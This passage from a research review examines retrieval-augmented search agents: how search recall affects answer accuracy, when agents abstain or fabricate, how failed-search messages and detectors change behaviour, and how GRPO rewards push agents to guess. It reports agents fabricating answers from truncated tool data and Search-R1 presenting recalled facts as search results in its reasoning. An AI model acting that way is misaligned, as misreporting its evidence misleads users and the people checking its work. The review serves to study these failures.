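Chroma left answers out of its main evaluation because a wrong answer could come from either the search model or the answering model. Its one test of answers used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did better with retrieved documents than without. Jiang and colleagues gave each searcher's documents to four frontier models, whose answers were generally more accurate when the searcher's recall was higher. On BrowseComp-Plus the same models did poorly from memory, so most of their correct answers must have depended on the documents. That is indirect evidence of grounding, but as with s3 and KARL, the test only compared answers with a reference. It didn't count unsupported claims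 or separate fabricated answers from abstentions.

A search can also score well for finding the answer without returning all the evidence. Chroma counts a search as successful once a returned document contains the answer, even if documents needed to confirm it are missing. The Burma run would pass this test despite its missing link. The choice of measure greatly affects the score. Context-1 scores 97% on HotpotQA in Chroma's report and 75% in Jiang and colleagues' test, which counts the share of gold documents returned.

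Recall also doesn't reflect which other documents a model returns. Context-1's average scores imply that about 60% of the documents it returns are not marked as relevant. Some of these will still be useful, but others may lead to the kind of mix-up that *Lazy Grounding* describes.

The rewards may even make unsupported answers more likely when the corpus doesn't contain the answer. Harness-1 loses 0.2 points for returning an empty list, while any other properly completed run earns at least a small positive reward, so it learns to always return something. The answering model then receives up to 30 documents with no sign that the search failed. Joren and colleagues found that some models abstain less often when given documents. Neither Chroma nor Jiang and colleagues tested questions whose answers were missing from the corpus.

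## Experiments that improve the documents and leave the answering model unchanged

Training a model to search can also change how it reads passages, how readily it answers and how it words the answer, so it is hard to tell how much of a higher score comes from better evidence. Some experiments avoid this by giving different documents to the same answering model, with the same weights and instructions. Any systematic difference in the answers must then come from the documents.

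In these experiments, better documents led to many more correct answers. The effect on fabricated answers varies more, because it depends on what a model does when evidence is missing.

### The same questions with better documents

Hsu and colleagues collected three sets of documents for the same HotpotQA questions. Llama 3 8B wrote the queries for the first set without training, for the second with a few-shot prompt, and for the third after LeReT training. Average recall was 54%, 64% and 80%, respectively. Four generators then answered the questions using each set. The table shows their exact match (EM) scores.

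| Generator | Recall 54% | Recall 64% | Recall 80% | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8 | 16.6 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.1 | 40.4 | 46.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.1 | 45.6 | 53.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4 | 33.4 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 17.3 |

Every generator improved with each better set of documents, but the smallest one made little use of the extra evidence. Each question has two gold documents, so an average recall of 80% means that at least 61% of the questions came with both. Even if all of Gemma's correct answers were to those questions, it had both documents and still failed on at least 42% of all questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, that figure is at least 7%, and some of those failures will be correct answers worded differently.

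GPT-4 gained the most but still scored below Llama 3.1 70B. The generators were prompted to base their answers only on the documents. GPT-4 followed this instruction closely, writing that the answer was not in the context where weaker models answered anyway. EM counts such an abstention as a failure and a lucky guess as a success. GPT-4's deficit shrank from 4.7 points with the worst documents to 2.8 with the best, as one would expect if it abstained mainly when evidence was missing. Some of its gain therefore probably came from abstaining less often, not from fabricating less. The test can't separate the two, because it measures whether answers are correct, not whether the documents support them.

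In their main experiments, where Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the answers, Hsu and colleagues report that EM rose about half as much as recall. That was the case for Llama 3 8B's searches on HotpotQA, where training added 22.4 points of recall and 11.5 of EM, but the ratio was closer to a third in the other three comparisons. On HoVer, the generator only has to judge whether a claim is true, so it can get many answers right without evidence, which leaves less room for improvement. Memory also limits the gain on HotpotQA. If the generator could already answer correctly from memory, finding the right document doesn't change its EM score, even though the answer now has support.

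### Giving a model all the evidence

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, tested the limiting case by giving the model every evidence document. To build the benchmark, they gave OpenAI's o3 the questions with their answers and had it search the web for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages and looked for missing ones. The researchers kept 830 questions, with an average of six evidence documents each.

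Memory helps little on these questions. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent specialised in web research answered only 4.6% of them without search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two models, first when they searched for themselves and then when they received the evidence.

| Model | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search | All evidence documents |
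|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

Both models could answer most of the questions when they were given the evidence. This also narrowed the gap between them from 25 points with embedding search to 10, so Qwen3's main weakness was searching. It made fewer than one search per question on average.

The jump to 93.5% overstates what better queries alone could achieve. In the searches, the models saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score with embedding search rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The complete set of evidence also contained no irrelevant documents, and because o3 and the students had chosen the pages to fit a known answer, a name that recurred across them was probably the right one.

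GPT-4.1 still failed on 6.5% of the questions. Human annotators checked these questions and found that the documents contained the answer, so better searching could not have prevented the errors.

### Changing the retriever

Chen and colleagues also ran the same agents with two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This test is less controlled than one that supplies fixed sets of documents, because an agent that sees different results also writes different queries. In the table, "evidence cited" is the percentage of an agent's citations that point to annotated evidence, and each cell gives the BM25 figure first.

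| Agent | Correct answers | Recall | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 → 35.4 | 16.4 → 36.9 | 37.0 → 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 → 36.1 | 23.0 → 50.8 | 35.1 → 58.9 |
| o3 | 49.3 → 63.5 | 56.6 → 73.2 | 86.7 → 91.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 → 70.1 | 61.7 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 83.4 |
| Search-R1 32B | 3.9 → 10.4 | 2.6 → 10.2 | not available |

The better retriever helped every agent, and a larger share of the citations pointed to real evidence. This suggests better grounding, although citing a relevant document doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from it. Search-R1 did no better than the untrained Qwen3 32B with the embedding retriever. It made fewer than two searches per question, so what it had learned from simpler questions helped little here.

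Chen and colleagues also asked most of the agents how confident they were in their answers. GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points with BM25 and by 55 with the embedding retriever. It was evidently very confident in many wrong answers, and better documents only partly corrected this.

BM25 did poorly partly because of its settings. One setting controls how much a repeated word adds to a document's score, and another controls how strongly the score is adjusted for the document's length. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in this benchmark average more than 5,000 words. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted both settings, which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 questions from 64% to 82%. On the full benchmark, their agent reached 74.6% with GPT-5 and BM25. GPT-5 with the embedding retriever had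 scored 73.0% by the same judge. The comparison somewhat favours BM25, because their agent could also look further down the rankings and they chose the settings using questions from the benchmark.

Their results also show that recall can be misleading, because it counts documents that the agent never sees and so can't use to support an answer. Each search ranked up to 1,000 documents, but the agent saw only five short excerpts unless it asked for more. With GPT-5.5, the rankings contained 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited only 58.9%. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, lengthening the rankings from 5 documents to 1,000 raised the share of evidence documents they contained from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the agent saw never exceeded 75%.

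### Scores on BrowseComp-Plus in 2026

The choice of retriever still makes a large difference to weaker agents. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research, scored 34.0% with BM25 and 48.7% with a four-billion-parameter embedding retriever.

The best agents have almost solved the benchmark. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three harnesses over the same index of passages and reached 94.9%, higher than GPT-4.1 scored when given all the evidence.

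| Harness | Evidence recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| OpenResearcher | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| CORE | 94.5 | 94.9 |

Here accuracy rose almost as fast as recall, much faster than in the LeReT test. This is probably because GPT-5.4 is better at using evidence and can rarely answer these questions from memory.

The high scores depend on a corpus of only 100,000 documents, collected around the questions. On a different set of questions, searching over six million Wikipedia articles, the same model and harness reached 51.3% accuracy with 57.9% recall. Difficulty finding the evidence therefore still seriously limits strong models in larger collections.

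### The cost of irrelevant passages

Retrieving more passages is an easy way to raise recall, but it also brings in more irrelevant text, which can make the answers worse, as *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this harm is real but fairly small for strong models.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents. Models received the document containing the answer, either alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either unrelated or on a similar topic but without the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

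| Documents added | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two unrelated | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two similar | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four unrelated | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four similar | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

The largest loss was about 6 points, even though each added document was 10 to 40 pages long. Similar documents hurt GPT-5 mini more than unrelated ones did, but the other two models showed no consistent pattern. The scoring counted abstentions as errors, so it is unclear whether the extra text made the models fabricate answers or just abstain more often.

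Missing evidence lowers scores far more. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from images of PDF pages, using either only the annotated evidence pages or a retriever's top three pages. When those three included all the evidence, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 4 points lower than with the evidence pages alone. When at least one evidence page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower.

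Older models were much easier to distract. Even when the three pages contained all the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Someone who checked only whether the cited page was relevant would have missed those errors.

The same division appeared when the models read every page of a document in batches instead of three retrieved pages. The scores of the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra rose by 3 to 4 points, GPT-5.5's score stayed about the same, and the other five models' scores fell by 3 to 13 points. For the strongest models, reading unneeded pages seems to hurt less than missing a needed one. But reading every page costs more; with GPT-5.4, it cost about ten times as much as reading three.

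Extra text may matter more in a long search, where it accumulates with every query. Vuong and colleagues gave the Tongyi agent a search tool that returned only the most relevant snippet of each passage, and the agent's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.8%. The new tool also ranked the passages better, so not all of the gain came from cutting irrelevant text.

### Wrong answers with and without sufficient documents

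Estimating fabrication requires counting wrong answers separately from abstentions, which none of these experiments did. Joren and colleagues counted them separately, and compared how the same models answered when the retrieved documents were sufficient to answer the question and when they were not.

Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about the famous laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but insufficient. A passage that traces the number to a room at CERN is sufficient. (That story is probably a myth.)

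Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, to label thousands of cases by whether the documents were sufficient. Its labels matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a program that only checked whether the documents contained the reference answer. By Gemini's labels, the documents were sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts with hand-picked sources, but for only about 45% in MuSiQue and 44% in HotpotQA.

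The models answered many questions correctly even without sufficient documents. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time with sufficient documents and 60% without. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 67% and 38%. Some of the correct answers without sufficient documents were guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. Such answers help explain why EM rose more slowly than recall in the LeReT test. If GPT-4o's figures held for every question, retrieving sufficient documents for ten more questions would add only about one correct answer.

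Models also abstained less once they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, a larger drop than Claude's or GPT-4o's. These figures apparently come from FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to abstain because the answers change over time. Fewer abstentions are an improvement if correct answers replace them, but wrong answers often replaced them instead. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval returned insufficient documents. Those questions are probably harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

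Strict instructions can instead make a model abstain from questions it could answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model told to answer only from the documents. The model received true but irrelevant passages in 147 runs and abstained in all of them. The same model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly from memory, about 6 points more than with ordinary retrieval. For example, when the search for Colin Kaepernick's football team failed, the model abstained, although it had correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without documents. Retrieval lowered this model's accuracy, but abstaining was the right response for a system that should only give supported answers.

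### What the measured rates imply for fabrication

Joren and colleagues also had the models answer the 115 difficult questions that people had labelled by hand. The documents were sufficient for 54.8% of them. Their measurements can replace the invented numbers in the earlier accounting identity. The last column shows what the overall rate would be if better searching raised sufficiency to 80% and the two measured rates stayed the same. All figures are percentages, and "wrong" excludes abstentions.

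| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Wrong overall | Wrong overall at 80% sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 17.8 |

The same improvement in searching would almost halve Claude's rate of wrong answers and barely change GPT-4o's. The reduction is the increase in sufficiency multiplied by the difference between the two rates:

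reduction = increase in sufficiency × (wrong rate with insufficient documents − wrong rate with sufficient documents)

For Claude this is 25.2% × 33.3 points, or 8.4 points. For GPT-4o it is 25.2% × 2.7 points, or 0.7 points.

This difference would hardly show in the rate of correct answers. The same calculation with the models' measured rates of correct answers gives a rise in overall score from 51% to 70% for Claude and from 56% to 71% for GPT-4o. Many of Claude's additional correct answers would replace wrong answers, while nearly all of GPT-4o's would replace abstentions. An experiment that measures only EM, like the LeReT test, could therefore find a large gain for either model without showing whether the model fabricates less.

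Suppose retrieving more passages raised sufficiency to 80% but made the model worse at using sufficient documents. By the same calculation, Claude's wrong rate with sufficient documents would have to rise by more than 10 points to cancel the benefit, while for GPT-4o a rise of less than 1 point would be enough.

These estimates are rough. Claude's 3.2% is based on only two wrong answers out of 63, and all five models date from 2024. The calculation also assumes that the questions with insufficient documents would not become harder on average as searching improved, which is probably too optimistic. An increase of 25 points is also large compared with the result of Huang and colleagues' experiment, where rewarding each query raised the share of questions with complete evidence by only 2 points. At Claude's rates, that would prevent about seven wrong answers per thousand questions.

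### Choosing when to answer

Because models make errors even with sufficient documents, and abstain too rarely without them, Joren and colleagues also tried to change when a model answers. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the reference answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient documents. Abstentions instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 questions kept their reference answers, and many of them probably had insufficient documents too, so the training may have mostly taught the model to answer whether or not its documents were sufficient.

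Their more successful method leaves the model unchanged and decides afterwards whether to show its answer. A small statistical model, a logistic regression, estimates the risk that an answer is wrong from two signals: the answering model's own confidence, and another model's judgment of whether the documents are sufficient. If the risk is above a threshold set by the developer, the system withholds the answer. A lower threshold gives fewer but more reliable answers.

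Adding the second signal to confidence generally raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2 to 10 points. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, where it was more than 5 points when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions. The second signal didn't improve accuracy for Gemma on MuSiQue, where only 18% of its answers were correct.

Joren and colleagues decided against having the model abstain whenever the documents were insufficient, because this would discard many correct answers. Those answers, however, mostly rest on memory or guesswork. Keeping the ones that are probably right makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but a system that promises answers supported by its sources should withhold such answers or at least label them as unsupported.

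## Experiments that remove the answer from the search index

In Joren and colleagues' study, the questions with insufficient documents were probably harder than the others, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of missing evidence on a model. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) avoided this problem by running the same questions twice, once with the evidence in the index and once without it. In the second run, even a well-written query could not find the answer.

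A retriever returns its highest-ranked passages even when none is relevant, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore also tested a tool that reports the failure. With this tool, some agents abstained almost every time, others answered from memory, and one invented search results.

### How the experiment works

The agents searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages by keyword (BM25). For the run without evidence, a filter removed the roughly 30 passages from the question's gold articles and any other passage containing the answer. The tool still returned a full list of results, so the agents couldn't detect the deletion from missing entries. A check of all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in these runs found none containing the answer.

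The experiment needed questions that became unanswerable after the deletion. A passage containing the answer had to rank in the top 20 when the question was used as the search query, and after the deletion the next 50 passages could not contain the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues also dropped yes-or-no questions and those with numbers or years as answers. Only 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions met these criteria, along with 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA questions, of which they used 300. The results therefore apply to questions with a fairly distinctive answer that is written down in few places.

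The agents could search up to eight times. All except Search-R1, which kept its own prompt, were told to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer the question.

The table shows how they responded to the unanswerable questions, as percentages averaged over the two datasets. The first figure in each cell is for when the search returned ordinary but irrelevant passages. The second is for when it instead returned a message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information.

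| Agent | Abstained | Wrong | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.8 → 94.0 | 81.7 → 4.9 | 3.8 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.4 → 99.8 | 62.3 → 0.2 | 4.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.2 → 57.3 | 49.7 → 26.4 | 12.1 → 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6 → 2.8 | 41.4 → 40.2 | 31.7 → 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 → 3.7 | 51.3 → 46.7 | 41.5 → 44.8 |
| Search-R1 7B | 0.0 → 0.8 | 95.6 → 93.8 | 4.1 → 5.1 |

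The remaining runs ended without an answer. Some answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently, so the wrong rates are upper limits.

With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. A program that only checked whether an answer appears in the retrieved text would have counted most of these wrong answers as grounded.

Averaged across the two Qwen models and Haiku, the message raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku did worse than this average on Natural Questions, where it abstained on only 34.2% of the questions and still gave wrong answers to 37.4% of them.

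For these three, a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess when the search results held no supporting evidence worked much less well. It raised abstention only to 32.3%. To follow it, a model has to detect on its own that the passages don't answer the question, and then abstain. A model can fail to abstain even when it detects the problem. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found internal signals of unanswerability in ten open models, which nevertheless leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

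### Irrelevant passages do more harm than an empty list

Chandradevan and colleagues tried five ways of reporting a failed search. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each of two agents abstained.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3 8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 15.2 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 40.7 |
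| Passages with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 20.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| An empty list | 85.6 | 96.7 | 25.3 | 71.7 |
| A code for "no result" | 83.3 | 96.0 | 25.3 | 74.0 |
| The code and an explanation | 90.7 | 97.3 | 34.2 | 80.3 |
| The same, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 94.9 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 91.7 |

For Qwen, nearly all the benefit came from removing the passages. An empty list worked about as well as a code, and a warning that left the passages in place hardly helped. The wording had more effect on Haiku, which abstained twice as often on Natural Questions when the message suggested "unknown" as an answer. Haiku may simply have been following the suggestion. If so, it would presumably also follow one that appeared by mistake.

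Experiments with other tools also find that agents are most likely to fabricate an answer when a failed call returns what looks like data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with files, databases and web requests, and changed only what one failed call returned. The agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750.

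An answer based on truncated data follows from everything the tool returned, so checking it against the tool's output won't reveal the mistake. Adding an instruction never to fabricate reduced fabrication after explicit errors but didn't help with truncated data. A search that finds only some of the relevant documents could cause the same kind of mistake when a question asks for a total or a complete list.

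Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper difference. They tested mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, using questions about invented company records that it couldn't answer from memory. When the tool reported an error, every response was honest about it. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest, compared with 8.1% for an empty result. Dishonest responses included false reasons for declining, but nearly all were made-up or garbled values.

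Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the model had to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. This fix is simple, but every tool result in the test was unusable, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the model would call a good result a failure. A blacked-out value is also much easier to recognise than a relevant-looking passage that lacks the answer.

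An empty list can also mislead a user who wants to know whether something exists. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested live commercial data services. One returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", without an error for either. In the 94 runs that ended with zero results, the agents tried another value in only 12% and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies.

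These searches failed because of the query, since the records did exist. Telling the agent that the index might not contain the information would have made matters worse. The solution was to tell the model which terms the service accepts. For a field whose description had given only one example, a full list of accepted values reduced the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. (Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company through which they reached the services.)

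### Search-R1's invented findings

Search-R1 almost never abstained. After a message that a search had failed, it searched more and then answered anyway. On Natural Questions, it searched 4.6 times on average instead of 2.9. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a supposed finding that no search had returned. For example, after four consecutive failed searches, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, so the model probably recalled the fact and presented it as a search result. Anyone who read the reasoning to check the answer would think a search had supported it.

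An obvious explanation is that Search-R1 was never rewarded for answering "unknown" during training. But results from one model can't prove this. Search-R1 is also the only agent whose prompt didn't offer "unknown" as an answer, and Chandradevan and colleagues did not test the model it was trained from. However, even with the message that suggested "unknown", Search-R1 abstained in only 4% to 5% of cases.

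*EchoSpec* provides better evidence because it separates the effect of the prompt from that of training. When the prompt permitted abstention, the released Search-R1 abstained on 36.6% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted from the index, so its usual prompt accounts for much of its failure to abstain. But it also abstained on 30.2% of the questions whose evidence was still there, so its abstentions depended little on whether the index contained the evidence.

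The same study then trained Qwen2.5 7B with Search-R1's method, using the permissive prompt throughout. In all three runs, abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. This is good evidence that the reward itself discourages abstaining. *EchoSpec* did not count invented findings, so the result doesn't establish that the reward causes them.

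### When the answer from memory is correct

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also mostly ignored the message, but their answers were far better. Averaged over both models and datasets, they answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly and 43% wrongly after being told that the search had failed.

By the definitions used so far, the correct answers are unsupported but not fabricated. Whether they count as failures is disputed. *In RAG We Trust?* found that a model given strict instructions withheld answers it knew, which is frustrating for someone who only wants to know Colin Kaepernick's team. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the opposite view. It tests systems on questions whose answers are missing from their documents and counts every attempted answer as a violation, even a correct one, on the reasoning that a system that answers such questions from memory will also do so where its memory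 is wrong.

The results for Sonnet and Opus favour the stricter view, at least for a system that is supposed to answer from its documents. Both models answered whether or not they knew, and were wrong slightly more often than right. If the documents were a company's private records instead of Wikipedia, presumably almost none of the answers would be correct, but the models might well keep answering. For a general assistant, an answer from memory seems acceptable if the assistant says it didn't find a source.

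The models' instructions were also ambiguous. They said to use the search tool and to answer "unknown" if unable to answer, but a model that remembers the answer is able to give it. The explicit system-prompt instruction removed this ambiguity and raised abstention on Sonnet and Opus to 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for the message, but they still answered most of the questions.

Telling Opus to rely on its documents reduced its correct answers much more than its wrong ones. On Natural Questions, correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. This may be because many wrong answers came from passages that looked relevant, so Opus took them to be supported, whereas no passage seemed to support the correct ones. If so, this instruction can make a model discard correct answers it already knows while still giving wrong answers based on passages it has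 misread.

### Detecting a failed search

The messages in these tests came from a program with perfect information about which questions were unanswerable. A real search tool would have to infer this from the results. The program never interrupted an answerable question, so the experiment's design guaranteed that accuracy on those questions would stay the same.

Chandradevan and colleagues tried several realistic detectors. The simplest uses 14 statistics of the keyword scores, such as the top score and the gap to the scores below it. Another uses a reranker, a model that reads the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. The tool reports a failure if the best passage scores too low. They set the thresholds on separate questions so that the detector would wrongly interrupt at most 5% of answerable ones, or 10% in a looser version. A third detector has Qwen3 8B judge each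 passage, removes those that can't support an answer, and reports a failure if none are left.

The table shows the results with Qwen3 8B as the agent. "Caught" is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the detector reported at least one failed search, and "false alarms" is the same percentage for answerable questions. Each cell gives the result for Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second.

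| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Abstained when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 12 |
| Keyword scores | 16 / 37 | 5 / 7 | 26 / 26 |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 26 / 39 | 4 / 6 | 29 / 32 |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46 / 61 | 8 / 11 | 45 / 45 |
| Language model judge | 61 / 71 | 28 / 34 | 54 / 57 |
| Perfect | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 97 |

Match scores are a poor guide to whether a search found the answer, because a passage can match a query closely without answering it. If the pages on Naratheinkha and Narathu were deleted, a search for "Naratheinkha father" could still return passages about other kings of Pagan and their fathers. The judge is better at distinguishing passages that answer the query from those that only match it, but it wrongly flagged about a third of the answerable questions. A stronger judge, such as the one Joren and colleagues used, might do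 better, though it would have to run after every search.

Some failures can't be detected by looking at one search at a time. In 8% to 24% of the searches without evidence, deleting passages from the index didn't change the results, because the query wouldn't have found those passages anyway.

False alarms also matter more when most questions are answerable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the index. At the rates for Natural Questions, the looser reranker would catch 46 of them and raise false alarms on about 74 of the other 900, so most of its alarms would be false. The drop in accuracy can still be small, because the model would have answered some of those questions wrongly anyway. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than a point with this detector. But with the language model judge, Haiku's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

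Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the bottleneck for agents that obey the message. That fits Qwen3 8B, but not Haiku. On HotpotQA, the looser reranker detected 85% of the unanswerable questions, but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 41% to 45%. Haiku searched about six times per question, and one reported failure apparently had little effect if the other searches returned passages.

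### Questions that no index can answer

Detectors of failed searches also help little when the question itself is faulty, because each search may still return relevant passages. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 such questions, each with two to five steps. One step rests on a false premise, asks for something nobody knows or leaves out a necessary detail. The models received no instructions about declining to answer.

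The best of ten models, Qwen3.5 397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. Access to search made nine of the ten worse. Depending on the model, search undid 20% to 67% of the model's correct refusals and corrected only 4% to 17% of its other responses. False premises were the easiest fault to spot, probably because a document can contradict them. Missing details were the hardest, and no model handled more than 12% of those questions correctly.

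The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if the answer were still in the index, and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6 27B did so on only 26.1%, but it used up its eight searches without answering on another 54.8%. Counting only fabricated answers would make Qwen look much more careful than GPT-5.4, even though it correctly declined fewer questions (16.2% against 25.2%).

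When a model declined to answer, it usually named the right fault. Xie and colleagues infer from this that the models' main difficulty is deciding not to answer, but the evidence is weak because a model that misses the fault has no reason to decline and so isn't counted. The search records support their view more directly. In 16% to 42% of the runs where a retrieved document had exposed the fault, the model kept searching and then answered the question anyway.

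## Training search agents to admit that they found too little

Instructions and messages from the search tool can make an agent abstain more often, but training that rewarded it only for answering still pushes it to answer. In 2026 several groups changed the reward. The best of these methods cut wrong answers by a quarter to a third while losing few correct ones. It is less clear whether the agents learned to recognise missing evidence.

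### Why guessing pays

Most search agents receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose an agent has found a passage on Naratheinkha but nothing about a dynasty, and a guess would be right with probability *p*. Guessing has an average reward of *p* and abstaining has a reward of 0, so guessing is the better policy even if *p* is 1%.

GRPO reinforces guessing when only correct answers earn a reward. Suppose that in a group of five attempts, one correctly guesses "Pagan", three name a wrong dynasty and one abstains. If the correct answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2 and the other four get −0.5. Training therefore discourages the abstention as much as the fabrications. If no attempt is correct, every advantage is zero, so this reward never reinforces an abstention.

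*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained with ReSearch, and told both models that they could answer "I don't know". On 80 questions, training raised correct answers from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to 36, while abstentions fell from 15 to 3. The sample is small, but the fall in abstentions is consistent with the larger one that *EchoSpec* measured.

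### Why a small fixed payment can backfire

An obvious remedy is to give the agent a fixed reward *a* for abstaining. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than guessing when *p* is below *a*, so a reward of 0.05 should affect only questions that the agent has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for abstaining on Qwen2.5 7B. With a reward of 0.05, a model trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. Without the abstention reward, the same training reached 49.3% accuracy.

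The likely cause is the way GRPO scales rewards. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts. If one attempt abstains and the other 15 are wrong, the reward for abstaining is the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. The abstention gets an advantage of +3.87 whether that reward is 0.05 or 0.9. *EchoSpec* proves the equivalent result for a penalty on wrong answers. If one of the 15 wrong attempts had been right instead, the correct answer would get +3.87, and an abstention rewarded with 0.05 would get about −0.06.

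A model that hasn't yet learned to search fails every attempt in many groups, and abstaining requires no searching. A tiny reward for abstaining can therefore teach it to abstain on every question. Once all 16 attempts in a group abstain, their rewards are equal, so training on that group no longer corrects the behavior.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that avoided the collapse. It had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. With fixed rewards of 0.2 to 0.8, it abstained on 24% to 44% of questions.

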